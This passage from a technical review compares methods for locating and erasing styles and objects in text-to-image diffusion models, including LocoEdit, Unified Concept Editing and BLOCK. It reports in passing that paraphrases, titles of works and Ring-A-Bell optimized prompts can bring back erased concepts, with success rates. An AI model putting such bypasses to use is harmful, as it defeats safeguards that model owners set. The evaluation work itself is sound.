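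In *Erasing More Than Intended*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found much less harm from the same method. When they erased an object such as a cat, accuracy on look-alikes such as tigers fell only from 85% to 83%. When they erased an artist, accuracy on similar painters fell from 69% to 61%. The two benchmarks differ so much that a single figure for side effects means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used. The 2024 LocoEdit paper doesn't report the obvious test, which would be to remove Van Gogh and then ask for a Cézanne, a Monet and a plain "painting".

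It also doesn't report whether the edits survive rewording. Edits made with Unified Concept Editing often don't. In tests by Amara and colleagues, erasing an artist cut accuracy from 72% to 21% on the artist's name, but only from 81% to 52% on paraphrased prompts. Broad categories are even harder to erase. After the same method erased "vehicle", Saha and colleagues could still get vehicles 94% of the time by asking for cars, buses and other specific kinds. LocoEdit's formula gives no reason to expect better, since a phrase that overlaps little with the edited one keeps its old keys and values. Tests should therefore include the titles of famous works as well as the artist's name, since a title was enough to get around DiffQuickFix.

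CLIP-Score mixes style with content, so style should be measured separately. One option is LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports it alongside CLIP-Score and an aesthetic score. A good edit should give a high LPIPS between the old and new images for the erased artist and a low one for all other artists. LPIPS also rises when the content changes, so people still need to look at the images and judge separately whether the style is gone and whether the scene is intact. For LocoEdit's images, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues report only CLIP-Scores and selected examples.

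## Where the methods fail, and what newer models require

In DeepFloyd, the only model in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* whose text encoder is T5, LocoGen finds controlling layers, but their position changes from prompt to prompt. LocoEdit fails on DeepFloyd, and the edited model produces meaningless images. The prompt swap that LocoGen depends on does not work in newer models such as SD3 and FLUX, because they use joint attention.

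### DeepFloyd

DeepFloyd's controlling layers start at layer 6 for the British monarch, layer 12 for both the US president and Van Gogh, who share the same layers, and layer 16 for Monet. Because the layers differ even between two painters, anyone who wanted to remove another artist's style would have to run the search again.

It is hard to judge how much the locations vary, because the researchers show example images for these four cases but give no average scores for DeepFloyd. The layer numbers are also as ambiguous as those for Stable Diffusion 1.5. If they refer to matrices, the locations are the fourth, seventh and ninth of 22 cross-attention layers, which are fairly close together.

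Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suspect that the edits fail because of how T5 encodes a prompt. In CLIP, a token cannot attend to later ones, so the token for "house" in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" contains no information about the painter. In T5, every token can attend to every other, which can spread information about Van Gogh across the whole prompt. LocoEdit maps only the last subject token, so it would miss the information in the other tokens. The researchers worry that mapping all the tokens would destroy too much of the prompt's other content.

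This explains only part of the failure. In CLIP too, tokens after the artist's name can carry information about him, yet LocoEdit still works. An edit that misses some of the information should also leave Van Gogh's style in place, not produce a meaningless image. Something else seems to be distorting tokens that the edit was not meant to change. T5's vectors may overlap strongly with one another, which would spread the edit to the rest of the prompt, but the researchers do not report how large that overlap is.

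DeepFloyd does have a stable location for another attribute, the words written in an image, such as the text on a sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that control these words. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the written word, gave the second prompt to one layer at a time, and read the resulting images with text-recognition software. Only layer 17 of DeepFloyd's 22 layers responded strongly. Swapping the prompt there raised the match with the new word from 0.24 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the match with the old word from 0.55 to 0.26. In SD-XL, they found three such layers out of 70.

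Another test, which the LocoGen experiments did not include, used a second prompt with a different scene as well as a different word. The image showed the new word but kept the old scene, so the layer controls the writing fairly selectively.

These results are compatible with LocoGen's. The prompt spells out the word that should appear on a sign, whereas a portrait of the British monarch requires the model to know who that is, and different facts may well pass through different parts of the model. T5 spreads information across tokens, but this doesn't interfere with a prompt swap, which replaces every token at once. That would explain why researchers can locate attributes in DeepFloyd with a swap but fail to edit them through a single token.

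### Why joint attention breaks the prompt swap

A UNet keeps the text embedding fixed, but SD3 and FLUX send the text through the network alongside the image. In each layer, text tokens and image patches attend to one another, and the layer updates both. By the tenth layer, the text representation contains information from the image and no longer resembles the encoder's output.

In models with joint attention, giving the tenth layer a fresh target embedding therefore exposes it to a kind of input it never received in training. The swap also affects later layers, which build on the altered text. LocoEdit has a related problem because its formula requires the vector for "Van Gogh" in advance, but under joint attention that vector depends on the rest of the image and on the denoising step.

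Staniszewski and colleagues get around the first difficulty by letting the model prepare the replacement itself:

1. Generate an image from the target prompt, and save the text keys and values that each layer computes along the way.
2. Generate an image from the original prompt, but overwrite the text keys and values in one layer with the saved ones.
3. Measure the result, and repeat for every layer.

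The chosen layer now receives keys and values in the form it normally would at that depth. In SD3, only layer 10 of 24 responded strongly. The match with the old word fell from 0.54 to 0.27, but the match with the new word rose only from 0.23 to 0.33, so the layer removes a word better than it writes the replacement.

The overwriting is less self-contained than a swap in a UNet. Text tokens also use the replaced keys and values, so the altered text still reaches later layers. The overwriting can locate an attribute in a model with joint attention, but it leaves the weights unchanged and so doesn't give LocoEdit a fixed vector to edit.

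### Ranking blocks by attention

Three of LocoGen's authors took part in a second approach, which replaces the search with a measurement. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three models built from transformer blocks instead of a UNet: PixArt-α and SANA, which use ordinary cross-attention, and FLUX, which uses joint attention. For each block, they calculated how much the tokens that name an attribute add to the image. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

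$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\|\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\right\|_2.$$

A block has $H$ parallel attention heads. In head $h$, $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that image token $i$ gives to text token $j$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the text token's value, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into the block's output. The norm measures the size of the total. Averaging the norm over image tokens, prompts and random seeds gives each block a score, and the $K$ blocks with the highest scores count as the location.

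A high score doesn't prove that a block matters for the style, because its contribution could concern something else. The researchers therefore check the selected blocks by giving them a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman". For FLUX, they run both prompts and replace the text entering the selected blocks with the text from the neutral run.

This method has two advantages over LocoGen. It can pick blocks that are far apart, which LocoGen's window cannot, and it scores all the blocks in one pass. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues compared it with a search over windows of adjacent blocks, much like LocoGen's, using six of the 28 blocks in both cases:

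| Method | Drop in CLIP-Score | Drop in style similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Window search | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
| Attention ranking | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The ranking was about 28 times faster than the window search but achieved only about 85% of its effect, even though the ranking could choose any six blocks. Restricting the window search to adjacent blocks did little harm in this model. The slower search may still be worth using for someone who needs to locate one artist carefully.

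The ranking also made it practical to study many artists, and the results differed greatly between them. In PixArt-α, using a neutral prompt in the four top-ranked blocks made about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognizable by the researchers' threshold. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, or 43% of the model. These differences count against the idea that style has one fixed place, and a location found for one artist may not work for another. Van Gogh is also the main example in the LocoGen experiments, where two layers out of 16 were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

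In FLUX, giving the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt suppressed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities much more than animals. SANA concentrates most kinds of knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spreads it more widely.

### LocoEdit on SD3.5 and FLUX

An independent group, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), tested LocoEdit on models with joint attention. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* compares their own method with LocoEdit and Unified Concept Editing, the related formula that changes every layer. They tested SD3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model that predicts an image at coarse resolution first and then at finer ones. They used a vision-language model, LLaVA, to classify the style or object in each image. LLaVA gave the same answer as two human raters for 84 of the 89 images whose style the raters agreed on.

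An image counts as a successful removal if LLaVA does not recognize the unwanted concept in it. Unedited models often pass this test for styles because they draw the requested style badly. The table therefore includes an unedited model's removal rate, calculated from LLaVA's accuracy on unedited images.

| Model | Concept | Unedited | LocoEdit | Unified Concept Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | Style | 38% | 41% | 62% |
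| FLUX | Style | 68% | 66% | 67% |
| Infinity-2B | Style | 61% | 81% | 69% |
| Infinity-8B | Style | 37% | 80% | 77% |
| SD3.5 | Object | 6% | 38% | 84% |
| FLUX | Object | 5% | 36% | 87% |
| Infinity-2B | Object | 4% | 86% | 72% |
| Infinity-8B | Object | 4% | 89% | 75% |

On SD3.5 and FLUX, LocoEdit removed almost no styles and only about a third of the objects. Style edits also reduced accuracy on objects, from 94% to 85% in SD3.5 and from 95% to 83% in FLUX. LocoEdit gave little protection against attacks that use an optimized prompt to bring back a removed concept. One of them, Ring-A-Bell, succeeded 58% of the time on the unedited SD3.5 and 57% after LocoEdit.

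These figures don't test LocoGen's idea that each attribute has its own layers. The prompt swap doesn't work with joint attention, so Kumar and colleagues instead took 100 random image captions, set the text keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time, and chose the three layers where this lowered the CLIP-Score most. This gave layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX, which they used for every style and object. These layers matter for following prompts in general, but they may not be the ones that control a particular style, such as Van Gogh's. A fairer test would first locate each concept with one of the two repairs for joint attention.

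In Infinity, as in Stable Diffusion, the text embedding stays fixed and reaches every layer by cross-attention. LocoEdit removed more than Unified Concept Editing did on Infinity, and it cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate on the larger model from 56% to 23%. Infinity's encoder is a version of T5, so T5 alone doesn't seem to rule out such edits. The fixed embedding may matter more. These conclusions are tentative because Kumar and colleagues describe LocoEdit's search as a comparison of activations instead of a prompt swap, and they don't specify whether they mapped only the last subject token.

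The edits to Infinity were also destructive. After LocoEdit removed a style, accuracy on objects fell from about 96% to 62% in the smaller model and 63% in the larger one. Unified Concept Editing changes every layer but did less damage, leaving accuracy on objects at 74% and 69%.

When Kumar and colleagues removed ten objects one after another, LocoEdit's combined score for removal and retention fell by more than 30 points on SD3.5 and Infinity-8B, and by roughly 15 to 20 points on FLUX. Each new edit starts from weights changed by the previous ones, and the formula does nothing to preserve the earlier results. Removing several concepts in a single calculation worked better, so an owner who receives a new request would be better off returning to the original weights and redoing all the edits together.

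Kumar and colleagues' own method, BLOCK, doesn't look for controlling layers at all. It works on the small layer between the text encoder and the rest of the network, where the text has not yet mixed with the image. BLOCK replaces this layer with a larger network that imitates it but uses only 32 active features per token. It then redirects the features that respond to the unwanted concept, so that they produce the output for an empty prompt. (SD3.5 and FLUX also have a second route for a summary of the prompt, which needs the same treatment.)

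In its inventors' tests, BLOCK removed 70% of styles and 68% of objects on SD3.5, and 89% of styles and 93% of objects on FLUX. It needs about an hour and a half of training per model, after which each removal takes about a second. On SD3.5, Unified Concept Editing removed more objects, but BLOCK better preserved the objects that weren't being removed.

### Does locating an attribute help to edit it?

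Research on language models has cast doubt on the idea that the best place to edit a model is where it keeps its knowledge. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing results poorly predict which layers are best to edit, and that an edit can succeed in a layer that tracing ranks low. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, offer a reason why a location may be an incomplete guide. Large networks often process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. They consider localization a useful starting point that needs further analysis.

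LocoGen is more likely than tracing to predict where an edit will work, because both it and LocoEdit change what a layer receives from the text. An edit is unlikely to work where LocoGen's swap has no effect. But a swap can succeed in layers where the edit produces nonsense, as it does in DeepFloyd.

The best evidence for locating layers comes from fine-tuning. Zarei and colleagues removed 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α by retraining only the five highest-ranked of its 28 blocks. This erased the styles about as well as retraining the whole model, and did less harm to other artists' styles and to general image quality. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

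Much of that benefit could come from changing fewer blocks, regardless of which ones. Retraining any five blocks would save time and memory, and would probably disturb the rest of the model less. Testing whether location matters would require comparing the five highest-ranked blocks with five random ones. The same comparison would answer the question for LocoEdit, with the formula and the number of layers held constant.

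Tuning a poorly chosen part of a model can work worse than tuning all of it. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Infinity-8B not to generate nudity. On a standard set of test prompts, a detector flagged 211 cases in the original model's images and 82 after they tuned the whole model. When they selected what to tune by layer alone, the count was 96 and image quality was also lower. In a model that generates images from coarse to fine, the location of a concept also depends on the resolution and on the position within the image. When they selected by layer, resolution and position together, the count was 75 and image quality was preserved slightly better than with full tuning.
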